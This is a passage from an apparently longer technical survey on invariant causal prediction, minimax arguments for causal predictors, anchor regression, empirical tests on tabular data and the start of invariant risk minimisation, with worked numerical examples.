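1. For every subset $S$ of the inputs, including the empty set, test the hypothesis $H_{0,S}$ that $S$ is invariant. Formally, there must be a coefficient vector $\gamma$, equal to zero outside $S$, and a noise distribution $F_\varepsilon$ such that in every environment $e$
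$$Y^e = X^e\gamma + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \perp X^e_S, \qquad \varepsilon^e \sim F_\varepsilon.$$
2. Reject the sets whose test fails at a chosen significance level $\alpha$, such as 0.05.
3. Return $\hat S$, the intersection of all the sets that remain.

In the four-input example, the intersection of the six sets is $\{X_1\}$, so ICP would correctly identify $X_1$ as a cause but leave open whether $X_3$ is one.

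Peters and colleagues offer two tests of $H_{0,S}$. The coefficient test leaves out each environment in turn, fits a regression to the others and predicts $Y$ in the environment left out. If the prediction errors are larger than sampling noise can explain, the regression is not the same everywhere, and ICP rejects $S$. The residual test fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment. The residual test is faster but ignores the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients.

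The residual test can also accept a set that is not invariant. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$ and $X_2 = X_1 + U$. $X_1$ has variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, while $U$ has variance 4 in the first and 1 in the second. The coefficient of $Y$ on $X_2$ is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so $\{X_2\}$ is not invariant. But the pooled regression of $Y$ on $X_2$ has coefficient 0.5, and its residuals have the same distribution in both environments. The residual test therefore accepts both $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_2\}$, and their intersection is empty. The coefficient test would detect the difference given enough data, because a regression fitted in one environment has twice the expected error variance in the other.

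For nonlinear relations, the hypothesis becomes that $Y$ is independent of the environment given $X_S$. Heinze-Deml and colleagues developed tests of this hypothesis in 2018. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (Fu and Jiang, 2026) describes one of these tests, which fits quantiles of $Y$ to the pooled data and checks whether the share of observations above the fitted quantile depends on the environment.

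### What ICP guarantees

Let $S^*$ be a set that really is invariant, such as the causal parents under the three premises. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, then

$$P[\hat S \subseteq S^*] \;\ge\; P[H_{0,S^*} \text{ not rejected}] \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha.$$

If the test accepts $S^*$, then $S^*$ is one of the sets being intersected, so $\hat S$ is contained in $S^*$. The test accepts $S^*$ with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, so $\hat S \subseteq S^*$ with at least that probability. Although ICP may run thousands of tests, this guarantee depends only on the test of $S^*$, so it needs no correction for the number of sets. Wrongly accepting other sets can only make $\hat S$ smaller.

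The guarantee protects against naming false causes but not against missing true ones, so a procedure that always returned the empty set would satisfy it. ICP does essentially this when there is only one environment. With no other environment to compare, the hypothesis for the empty set is true, and intersecting the empty set with any other accepted sets gives the empty set. With unlimited data, adding an environment can only remove sets from the accepted collection, so the list of identified causes can grow but never shrink.

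Peters and colleagues give two conditions that each make the list complete in a linear Gaussian SEM. The first is that, for every input, some environment fixes that input alone at a value other than its usual mean. The second is that one extra environment randomly disturbs the noise of all the inputs at once. For some causal graphs, a single intervention on the right parent identifies every parent, whereas an intervention on an effect of $Y$ can only rule that effect out. Likewise, in the three-variable example, changing $\beta$ rules out $X_2$ but leaves the empty set invariant, so ICP returns nothing. Adding an environment in which $X_1$ has variance 25 raises the variance of $Y$ from 2 to 26. ICP then rejects the empty set, which leaves only $\{X_1\}$.

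### An example in which ICP rejects the true cause

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce IRM with an example that violates ICP's assumption about noise:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, s), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, s), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0, s)$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance $s$, which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The arrows are the same as in the earlier three-variable example, with $X_1$ as the cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ as its effect. But the scale of $X_2$ is now constant, and the environments differ in the variance of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$.

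One can treat each input as an estimate of $Y$, with error variance $s$ for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_2$. Weighting each input by the inverse of its error variance gives the least-squares predictor of $Y$ from both, $(X_1 + sX_2)/(1 + s)$, whose coefficients depend on $s$. The table shows this regression and the three simpler ones.

| Inputs used | Coefficients, $s = 10$ | Coefficients, $s = 20$ | Residual variance, $s = 10$ | Residual variance, $s = 20$ |
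|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 20 | 40 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| $X_2$ | 20/21 | 40/41 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | (1/11, 10/11) | (1/21, 20/21) | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Of the three regressions that use at least one input, only the one on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments. ICP rejects it anyway, because the residual variance doubles from 10 to 20 and $H_{0,S}$ requires the noise to have the same distribution in every environment. With unlimited data, ICP rejects all four sets and identifies no causes.

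With limited data, the result can be worse. With 1,000 observations from each environment, the residual test at the 5% level will almost certainly reject the empty set and $\{X_1\}$, whose residual variances differ by a factor of two across environments. It will usually accept $\{X_2\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$, because the variances of their pooled residuals differ by only about 2% and 4%. The intersection is $\{X_2\}$, so ICP reports the effect as a cause. This does not contradict the theorem, since no set in this example satisfies the invariance assumption. Peters and colleagues expect a violated assumption to lead mostly to an empty answer, but their argument assumes tests powerful enough to reject every false hypothesis.

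One remedy, used in environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS; Fan and colleagues, 2024), is to require only that the coefficients stay the same. IRM with squared error also ignores changes in residual variance. EILLS chooses a set of inputs and their coefficients by minimising the pooled squared error plus a penalty, which grows when the residuals in any environment correlate with a chosen input. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) states that EILLS works when every set containing an input correlated with the noise in $Y$ has different regression coefficients in at least two environments. The example above meets this condition, so EILLS can in principle recover $X_1$.

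However, the residual variance is sometimes the only sign that a variable is an effect. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ both have variance 1 in every environment. The effect is $X_2 = Y + \eta$ in one environment, with $\eta$ of variance 2, and $X_2 = Y/2 + \eta$ in the other, with $\eta$ of variance 1.5. The coefficient of $Y$ on $X_2$ is 1/2 in both environments, but the residual variance is 1 in the first and 1.5 in the second. In simulations of a slightly perturbed version, EILLS often included the effect. Zhang and colleagues designed this case to favour their own method, which compares coefficients and variances, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises. Still, neither requirement is better in general, because checking the variance excludes the true cause when the target's noise level changes, and ignoring the variance can include an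 effect.

Fu and Jiang hold a quantile of $Y$ constant instead. Their model requires that, for a chosen level $\tau$, the noise falls below zero with probability $\tau$ whatever the values of the causes. In the example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the noise is symmetric around zero, so the median of $Y$ given $X_1$ is $X_1$ in both environments. The 90th percentile is not invariant, since it lies about 4.1 above $X_1$ when $s = 10$ and 5.7 above it when $s = 20$. The method is mainly meant to find causes that act mostly on the extremes of $Y$ and have little effect on its average.

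### Results on simulated and real data

Peters and colleagues tested ICP on simulated linear Gaussian SEMs in 100 settings, with 1,000 datasets for each. ICP kept the probability of selecting any false cause at about 0.05 or lower, as intended, while every other method reached 0.4 or more in some settings. The test of error control was fairly demanding because the random interventions could target the response variable itself, which violates ICP's assumptions.

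ICP was less successful at finding the complete set of causes, with the highest rate of exact recovery in only 23 of the 100 settings. LiNGAM, which uses non-Gaussian noise to infer the direction of causation, was best in 54. Peters and colleagues also tested a method that searches over causal graphs, giving it the list of variables that the interventions had changed, and it was best in 14. ICP is therefore the better choice when the main aim is to avoid false causes, but often not when the aim is to find all the true ones.

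The yeast study is a harder test because the data come from real cells and researchers can check the answers with later experiments. The data record the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary (wild-type) yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. As in the earlier gene-knockout example, the ordinary samples formed one environment and the deletion strains the other. To avoid testing on the training data, Peters and colleagues divided the deletions into three groups and looked for the effects of genes in one group using only the other two.

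A predicted effect of gene $A$ on gene $B$ counted as correct if deleting $A$ moved the activity of $B$ into the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. ICP found eight significant pairs that could be checked against the deletion data, and six were correct. Each competing method had one or two correct pairs among its top eight. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, and would get more than four of eight pairs right less than once in a thousand attempts.

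This is good evidence that ICP selects pairs much more accurately than chance, but eight is a small number for a dataset with thousands of genes. Accuracy depended on a check that discarded a target gene if no set of variables fitted it well. When Peters and colleagues loosened this check, the residual test produced 21 pairs, of which nine were correct. The criterion also counts indirect effects as correct, so the study shows that ICP can find causes, but not that it can distinguish direct causes from indirect ones.

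In practice, many sets of attributes can pass the invariance test. Peters and colleagues used data on 4,739 American school pupils to study which recorded attributes affect whether a pupil obtains a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils into two environments at the median distance to the nearest four-year college, 10 miles. Of the 8,192 possible sets of attributes, 1,565 passed. For each attribute, they combined the confidence intervals for its coefficient from all the accepted sets. Only two combined intervals excluded zero, showing a positive effect for the pupil's test score and a negative effect for having a father without a college degree. These are plausible causes, but no experiment confirms them, and an unmeasured influence such as parental encouragement could affect both test scores and degrees.

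### The cost of searching variable sets

With $p$ inputs, there are $2^p$ sets to test. That is manageable for the school data, but 1,000 inputs would give more than $10^{300}$ sets. ICP can stop at once if the empty set passes, since the answer is then empty. A useful answer normally requires the full search, unless the researcher assumes that $Y$ has at most $s$ causes, which reduces the number of sets to the order of $p^s$. The researcher can also select promising inputs by ordinary regression first. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues selected ten candidate genes for each target and tested sets of at most three, which left 176 sets per target. The guarantee then also requires that the preselection kept all the true causes.

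Gu and colleagues show that a better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. They consider the simplified task of deciding, from the exact variances and covariances of all the variables in two environments, whether any non-empty set of inputs has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both. They prove that this is NP-hard by translating 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a pair of covariance matrices. A fast algorithm for the task would therefore make it possible to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The result holds even when the environments differ enough to identify the causes.

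Approximation doesn't avoid the difficulty either. In ordinary regression with many irrelevant inputs, finding the best subset is also hard, but a fast method called the lasso still predicts well under mild conditions. For invariant prediction, Gu and colleagues show that the error of any fast method can shrink arbitrarily slowly as data accumulate, unless all NP problems have fast solutions. These are worst-case results, and particular problems may be much easier. Gu and colleagues also propose a faster method that penalises each input according to how much the predictions could vary across environments when the model includes it. It recovers the causal coefficients when the relations among the variables have a suitably simple structure.

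Zhang and colleagues reduce the computation by testing one input at a time. For each input $k$, they look for the most invariant set that excludes $k$. If even that set is clearly not invariant, every invariant set must contain $k$, so $k$ is a cause. This takes $p$ tests instead of $2^p$. Each test still involves a search over sets, but an optimisation program can discard at once large groups of sets that provably cannot beat the best one found so far. In their experiments, the method found more true causes than ICP while keeping false ones under control. The running time of the exact search still rises quickly with the number of inputs, and the error guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

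*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) uses a statistical model in which every input either helps to produce $Y$, with one coefficient shared by all environments, or depends on $Y$, with a separate coefficient in each environment. The method computes how probable each of these roles is given the data, and samples probable combinations of roles instead of listing them all. Modelling the effects explicitly is useful because an effect can have a stable relation to $Y$ and pass a test of invariance. But the method's identifiability conditions still require the environments to differ. For a single effect, the strength of its dependence on $Y$ relative to its own noise must change between at least two environments. The model also treats the causes as independent of one another, which is often false.

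ICP would be unsuitable for images even with a faster search. It chooses among the variables in the dataset, so it can only succeed if some of them are causes of the target. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this assumption is awkward for pixels. The shape of a cow depends on many pixels, and a given pixel may show part of the cow in one photograph and grass in the next, so no fixed subset of pixels can serve as the set of causes.

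## When the causal predictor is the best one to use

Searching for causes is difficult, and the usual reason for doing it in prediction is the minimax claim that the predictor using only the target's causal parents has the lowest possible worst-case risk. This claim is a theorem, but it depends on which environments the worst case is taken over. When the theorem's premises fail, the causal predictor can be much worse than other predictors.

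### The claim and its proof

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, start from a set $S^*$ of inputs that is invariant in ICP's sense across the training environments. They also assume that the same relation holds in the test environment, and that $Y$ is a linear function of $X_{S^*}$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\mathcal{P}$ contain every test distribution that meets these assumptions, whatever happens to the other inputs. Under a technical condition on densities, the regression of $Y$ on $X_{S^*}$ then solves

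$$\min_{\beta}\; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_P\left[(Y - \beta^\top X)^2\right].$$

The regression on $S^*$ has risk $\sigma^2$ under every distribution in $\mathcal{P}$. In one of these distributions, all the other inputs are noise, independent of $Y$ and $X_{S^*}$. No predictor can have a risk below $\sigma^2$ under that distribution, so none has a lower worst-case risk than the regression on $S^*$.

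This proof does not rely on causality. The causal parents are one possible choice of $S^*$, provided that nobody intervenes on the target. If all the inputs together are invariant, as under covariate shift, the same theorem favours using all of them. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore look for the sets that pass an invariance test and choose the one with the lowest validation error, even if it contains effects of the target. When the training environments are identical, their method keeps every input, whereas ICP would return the empty set. Nobody can use the training data to check that the invariance will extend to the test environment, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no useful guarantee is possible without such an assumption.

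Arjovsky and colleagues state the claim for the set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ of environments that valid interventions can produce. They write that a predictor is invariant across $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ if and only if it attains the optimal worst-case risk, and if and only if it predicts the average of $Y$ given the causal parents of $Y$. This version assumes that interventions on other variables may be arbitrarily strong, that they never change the average response of $Y$ to its causes, and that no hidden variable affects both the inputs and $Y$.

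### The price of invariance

The example with which Arjovsky and colleagues introduce IRM shows how much the first premise matters. There $X_1$ causes $Y$, $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, and the variance $s$ of both $X_1$ and the target's noise is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Write $v$ for the variance of the noise in $X_2$, which is 1 in training. The predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ has risk

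$$R(a,b) = s(1-b)^2 + s(1-a-b)^2 + v\,b^2.$$

Pooled least squares gives $a = 0.0625$ and $b = 0.9375$. Its squared error is 0.92 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second, compared with 10 and 20 for the causal predictor $X_1$. Requiring invariance protects against changes to $X_2$, but it makes the error about 11 times as large in the first environment and 21 times as large in the second.

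At $s = 10$, the causal predictor does better only if those changes raise $v$ above about 11.3. For example, the variance of the noise in a laboratory test would have to grow to more than eleven times its original value before a doctor did better by ignoring the test.

Suppose next that the noise can grow only up to a known limit $V$. The predictor with the lowest worst-case risk at $s = 10$ then weights the effect by $b = 10/(10+V)$ and the cause by $1-b$.

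| Largest noise variance planned for, $V$ | Weight on the effect | Worst-case risk up to $V$ | Beats the causal predictor until $v$ reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 9.09 | 210 |
| No limit | 0 | 10.00 | never better |

For every finite $V$, the best predictor uses the effect. This predictor also leaves a margin for error, because it outperforms the causal predictor until the noise variance reaches $2V + 10$, more than twice the planned limit. When shifts are bounded in this way, the causal predictor is too cautious even for someone who cares only about the worst case.

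The kind of shift matters as well as its size. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) proves that the causal function is a minimax solution if the set of environments contains at least one intervention that makes the inputs independent of the hidden influences on $Y$. In the running example, such an intervention could replace $X_2$ with random numbers that have its usual variance of 21. The readings would look ordinary, but the pooled predictor's risk would rise to about 37, while the causal predictor's would stay at 10. The choice of predictor for a future laboratory therefore depends both on how noisy its test might become and on whether the test might stop responding to the disease at all.

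For linear predictors, Christiansen and colleagues give a second sufficient condition, that the interventions create unlimited variation in every direction of the input space. If the environments meet neither condition, a non-causal predictor may do better, but only if we know which interventions to expect. The non-causal predictor's worst-case risk is no higher than the causal function's if all the actual interventions belong to the expected set, but it can be higher if some do not.

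The causal predictor can also do better on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a linear model in which the coefficient linking the target to its effect is drawn separately for each environment. If the draws have mean zero, the pooled predictor's average test error is at least as large as the invariant predictor's. If the mean is not zero, they prove the same result only when the coefficient varies enough between environments. Using an effect whose coefficient usually has the same sign can improve predictions on average, even if the coefficient's size varies somewhat.

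### Changes to the target's equation

The second premise, that nobody intervenes on the target's mechanism, matters because the causal predictor can do badly when that mechanism changes. Suppose that in a new environment with $s = 10$ and $v = 1$ the influence of $X_1$ on $Y$ changes sign, so that $Y \leftarrow -X_1 + N_Y$. The causal predictor's risk rises from 10 to 50. The pooled predictor's risk is only 1.07, because $X_2$ still measures $Y$ closely despite the change in how $Y$ is produced. Similarly, a blood test that detects a disease can remain accurate when a new treatment changes how exposure leads to illness.

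Such changes are common where human institutions are involved. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), give the example of smaller school classes, which may have improved results in Tennessee but helped much less in California. They note that social scientists generally see no reason to expect a causal relationship to be universal.

### Hidden causes of both inputs and target

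Dropping the third premise has a less obvious consequence. Let an unmeasured variable $H$ affect both the input and the target:

$$X \leftarrow H + N_X, \qquad Y \leftarrow X + H + N_Y,$$

where all three sources of variation have variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, since raising $X$ by one unit raises $Y$ by one unit. But regression gives 1.5, because a high $X$ also suggests a high $H$. In the training environment, the regression has risk 1.5 and the causal function has risk 2. If someone then sets $X$ at random with the same variance as before, the risks are 2.5 and 2.

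The theorem of Christiansen and colleagues implies that the causal function is still the minimax solution for these two environments. But regressing $Y$ on its only measured parent gives the wrong function. To find the causal function, the researcher needs something more, such as a variable that affects $X$ and affects $Y$ only through $X$. If the interventions only add to $X$ and leave its link with $H$ intact, the causal function is generally not the minimax solution.

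Interventions that change how strongly $H$ affects $X$ create a further problem. Christiansen and colleagues construct a family of models that all produce the same training distribution but behave differently under such interventions. No predictor is close to optimal in all of these models, so the training data cannot identify a near-optimal predictor, even though they identify the causal coefficient.

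The hidden variable's distribution may also differ between environments. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, simulate a case in which $Y$ rises with $X$ within each environment, but environments with a high average $X$ have a low average $Y$ because of the hidden variable. Linear regression on the pooled data gets the sign of the relation wrong, and IRM behaves similarly. Adding summary statistics of $X$ for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, recovers the right sign because they carry information about the hidden variable. Adding another measured variable that carries such information improves the predictions further. Reddy and colleagues argue that a good predictor in this setting must learn relations specific to each environment as well as invariant ones.

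### Minimising the worst training risk

Minimising the largest risk among the training environments did not lead to the cause in the three-variable example. Deep-learning researchers call one version of this method group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. The general objective is

$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \left[R^e(f) - r_e\right],$$

where the baseline $r_e$ can stop a noisy environment from dominating. A short argument shows why this only reweights the training environments, as Arjovsky and colleagues found. Introduce a number $t$ and minimise it subject to $R^e(f) - r_e \le t$ for every $e$. Under standard regularity conditions, the solution comes with weights $\lambda_e \ge 0$, one for each constraint, that sum to 1 and satisfy

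$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \lambda_e \nabla R^e(f) = 0.$$

This is also the condition for a stationary point of the weighted average risk $\sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f)$. The baselines affect the weights, but some weighting of the training data could still have produced the same solution.

In the running example, any such weighting gives an average $s$ between 10 and 20, so the coefficient on the effect is between 0.909 and 0.952. With baselines of zero, all the weight goes to the noisier environment and the coefficient is 0.952. The effect doesn't become unreliable in either training environment, so no weighting of the two can produce a predictor that avoids it.

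Minimising the worst training risk protects against a change in the proportions of the training environments. If a new population consists of a share $q$ from the first environment and $1-q$ from the second, its risk is $qR^1(f) + (1-q)R^2(f)$, which cannot exceed the larger of $R^1(f)$ and $R^2(f)$. This guarantee covers a hospital that expects the same kinds of patient in a different mix, but it does not cover a change such as a new scanner.

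Arjovsky and colleagues say that, in their example, robust learning interpolates, working for noise levels between the two training values, while IRM extrapolates to all noise levels. This description understates how well the robust predictor does on squared error. At $s = 1{,}000$ with $v = 1$, its risk is about 3.2, while that of the causal predictor is 1,000. When only $s$ changes, the causal predictor has lower risk only if $s$ falls below about 0.91. Interventions on $X_2$ are the serious danger to the robust predictor.

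### Anchor regression and causal regularisation

Between the pooled predictor and the causal one lies a range of compromises. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, lets the user choose among them according to the size of shift they expect. It requires an anchor $A$, an observed variable that influences the system from outside, such as the environment label. Let $P_A$ stand for the part of a quantity that a linear regression on $A$ can predict. The method minimises

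$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left((I - P_A)(Y - X^\top b)\right)^2\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(P_A(Y - X^\top b)\right)^2\right].$$

The first term is the squared error that the anchor cannot explain, and the second is the squared error that it can. At $\gamma = 0$, the second term drops out, which is the same as removing the anchor's influence from all variables before running least squares. At $\gamma = 1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is pooled least squares. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the method becomes instrumental-variable regression, which requires that the anchor not predict the errors. This recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects $Y$ only through $X$ and moves $X$ in enough directions.

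Adding an anchor to the hidden-variable example shows how this works. Let $X \leftarrow A + H + N_X$, with $A$ of variance 1 in training, and leave the equation for $Y$ unchanged. The objective becomes

$$(2 + \gamma)(1-b)^2 + 2(1-b) + 2,$$

which is smallest at $b = 1 + 1/(2+\gamma)$. The coefficient is 1.5 at $\gamma = 0$, 1.33 at $\gamma = 1$, and approaches the causal value of 1 as $\gamma$ grows. The same expression is also the ordinary risk in an environment where $A$ has variance $\gamma$. Minimising it therefore gives the lowest worst-case risk over all environments in which that variance is at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 4$ this worst case is 1.83, compared with 2 for the causal function.

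The general guarantee has the same form. In a linear system where the anchors contribute a term $MA$ to the equations, the objective equals the largest risk over new shifts $u$ in place of $MA$ that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[uu^\top] \preceq \gamma\, M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top.$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that the shifts are no larger than the right-hand side in any direction. New shifts may therefore be up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large as those in training, but only in directions in which the anchors already move the system.

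Anchor regression cannot help in the running example if the anchor is the environment label. Every variable has mean zero in both environments, so the label predicts no part of the error linearly, and the method reduces to pooled least squares for every positive $\gamma$. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, compare variances and covariances as well as means. Their method takes two environments, writes $R_+$ for the sum of the risks and $R_\Delta^+$ for a version of their difference that is never negative, and minimises

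$$\tfrac{1}{2}R_+(\beta) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}R_\Delta^+(\beta).$$

Here $\gamma = 0$ gives pooled least squares, so the scale differs from that of anchor regression. Berarducci and colleagues prove that the objective is exactly the worst-case risk over all distributions whose second moments stay within a bound. The bound is the training average plus $\gamma/2$ times the (suitably adjusted) difference between the environments. The proof requires finite second moments but does not assume that the environments come from a causal system, linear or otherwise.

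This kind of robustness can move the predictor away from the causal one. In the running example, the weight on the effect is $(15 + 5\gamma)/(16 + 5\gamma)$, which rises from 0.94 towards 1 as $\gamma$ increases, while the weight on the cause falls to zero. This happens because the two environments differ only in $s$, and the effect predicts $Y$ very well however large $s$ becomes. If instead both environments had $s = 10$ and the noise variance of $X_2$ were 1 in one and 5 in the other, the limit would be the causal predictor. For a causal interpretation, Berarducci and colleagues require the average product of each input with the causal predictor's error to be the same in both environments. The original example doesn't meet this requirement, because the average for the effect is $s$, which doubles from 10 to 20.

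Choosing $\gamma$ therefore means judging how far future environments will shift in the directions seen in training. Neither method can protect against an intervention on a variable that no training environment disturbed.

### A test on sixteen prediction tasks

To test whether real shifts are strong enough to favour causal predictors, Nastl and Hardt examined 16 classification tasks with tabular data, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They grouped each task's features after consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as "causal" if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences the feature. A wider "arguably causal" group added features whose influence on the target is plausible or runs both ways.

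One task was to predict whether a person has a diabetes diagnosis, with domains defined by race. Of the 25 features, four counted as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can also change how people live. Six features, including high blood pressure and heart disease, were anti-causal, meaning they are effects of the target.

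The study trained about 42,000 models for its main results and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. Within error bars, models with all features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, in both the training domains and the new ones. Models with arguably causal features came second, and models with only causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common label. Models with all features also lost no more accuracy on new domains, and in seven tasks they lost significantly less than models with only causal features. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy on new domains in all five tasks where the researchers could test it.

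Mislabelling a single feature does not explain the result. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Smaller sets beat the full set only in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. Dropping the feature that records the skill being tested improved accuracy on new domains there, although that skill is clearly a cause of the outcome.

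The labelling may still contain larger errors. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three datasets with the widest gaps between causal and full models. Many features labelled causal or arguably causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, had the largest concept shifts, while many non-causal features hardly shifted. They conclude that the labels were wrong or that unmeasured variables affected both features and target. The second explanation seems likely in census data. But the plots show the shift for each feature separately, and the theory guarantees a stable relation to the target only given all the causes together. A large shift in one feature therefore does not prove that it is mislabelled.

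Machlanski and colleagues also simulate data in which the influence of the non-causal features reverses sign between training and test. The causal predictor then does better, so a strong enough shift can reverse the ranking. However, their equation for the target contains the supposedly non-causal features, which would be causes if the equation were read as structural. Nastl and Hardt found in their own simulations that causal features did better only under a strong shift. The two groups agree on more than their exchange suggests, since Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the minimax theorem but argue that data of this kind are unlikely to meet its assumptions. If experts with access to the literature cannot assemble a complete and unconfounded set of causes, the theorem gives little practical reason to discard the other features.

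Reddy and colleagues suggest that the full models succeed because non-causal features can act as proxies for hidden variables whose distribution changes between domains. Nastl and Hardt suggest a simpler explanation, that the domains may be reweighted versions of one another, so the best classifier in one is the best in all. This conclusion holds if the weights depend only on the inputs, as under covariate shift. But that explanation fits poorly with the census comparison of California and Puerto Rico, where Liu and colleagues attributed most of the loss of accuracy to a change in $P(Y \mid X)$.

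### Whether adapting to shifts requires a causal model

So far the question has been whether causal knowledge makes a predictor robust. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a result in the other direction. They consider a decision-maker that observes some variables and then chooses an action. Its utility depends on the action and the state of the world. If the decision-maker can adapt well enough to a wide enough range of shifts, it must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that matter for its utility.

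The theorem has demanding conditions. The action must not influence the variables that the utility depends on, which holds for a forecast that nobody acts on. The best policy must differ between some distributions of those variables, since otherwise one fixed rule would be enough. The decision-maker must know which shift has occurred and respond with low regret, meaning expected utility close to the best achievable under that shift. The shifts must include interventions on each variable and random mixtures of those interventions. For almost all causal models that meet these conditions, optimal policies determine the causal graph and its probabilities exactly, and policies with small regret determine them approximately.

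The proof infers the causal model from the decision-maker's choices. An observer gradually changes the mixture of two interventions until the decision-maker switches to a different action. At that point the two actions have equal expected utility, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. With enough of these equations, the observer can work out the causal model.

The theorem does not imply that a robust predictor should use only causes. In the running example, someone who knows $s$ and $v$ should give the effect a weight of $s/(s+v)$ and the cause the rest. This requires causal knowledge of how $Y$ produces $X_2$. The causal predictor does not use that knowledge or adapt to $s$ and $v$. At $s = 10$ and $v = 1$, its risk is 10, although 0.91 is achievable. Its regret is therefore large, even though it has the lowest possible worst-case risk over unlimited interventions on $X_2$.

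## Invariant risk minimisation and its first results

ICP does not work on images, because no fixed set of pixels can be the causes of the label. Arjovsky concludes that the causal relations in such problems are between latent variables, which nobody measures directly. A method for images therefore has to construct suitable variables from the pixels before checking whether their relation to the label is stable.

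The same difficulty can arise with two inputs. In the running example, $X_1$ causes $Y$, $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, and the variance $s$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Suppose an instrument records only the sum $U = X_1 + X_2$ and the difference $V = X_1 - X_2$. The coefficient of $Y$ on $U$ alone is 0.588 in the first environment and 0.594 in the second. On $V$ alone it is −0.909 and −0.952, and the regression on both variables also changes. No non-empty set of recorded variables has the same coefficients in both environments, so a search over sets finds nothing useful. Yet $(U+V)/2$ equals $X_1$, and regressing $Y$ on this average gives a coefficient of 1 in both. IRM can find such a combination because it searches over functions of the inputs instead of subsets of them.

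### A representation that elicits an invariant predictor

A representation $\Phi$ turns the raw input into features, and a final predictor $w$ acts on those features. In a neural network, $w$ is usually the last layer and $\Phi$ is everything before it. Arjovsky and colleagues say that $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor $w \circ \Phi$ across a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ if the same $w$ is optimal in all of them:

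$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}.$$

The comparison is only with other final predictors on the same $\Phi$. A predictor that uses different features may well have lower risk in some environments.

For two common losses, the definition amounts to a condition on averages. Under squared error, the best prediction for inputs with $\Phi(X) = h$ is the average of $Y$ among them. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. The best prediction is then the true probability of each label given $h$, which for a label of 0 or 1 is again the average of $Y$. If $w$ can be any function, $\Phi$ therefore elicits an invariant predictor exactly when

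$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every pair of environments and every value $h$ that occurs in both. A value that occurs in only one environment imposes no constraint, because $w$ can take whatever value is best for that environment.

In the running example, $\Phi = X_1$ satisfies the condition, since the average of $Y$ given $X_1$ is $X_1$ in both environments. A constant representation satisfies it too, because $Y$ has mean zero in both, but it is useless for prediction. IRM therefore looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest summed risk:

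$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

The constant predictor has a summed risk of $20 + 40 = 60$ and the predictor that uses only $X_1$ has $10 + 20 = 30$, so IRM selects $X_1$, the cause. The least-squares predictor that uses both inputs has a much lower summed risk, but it violates the constraint.

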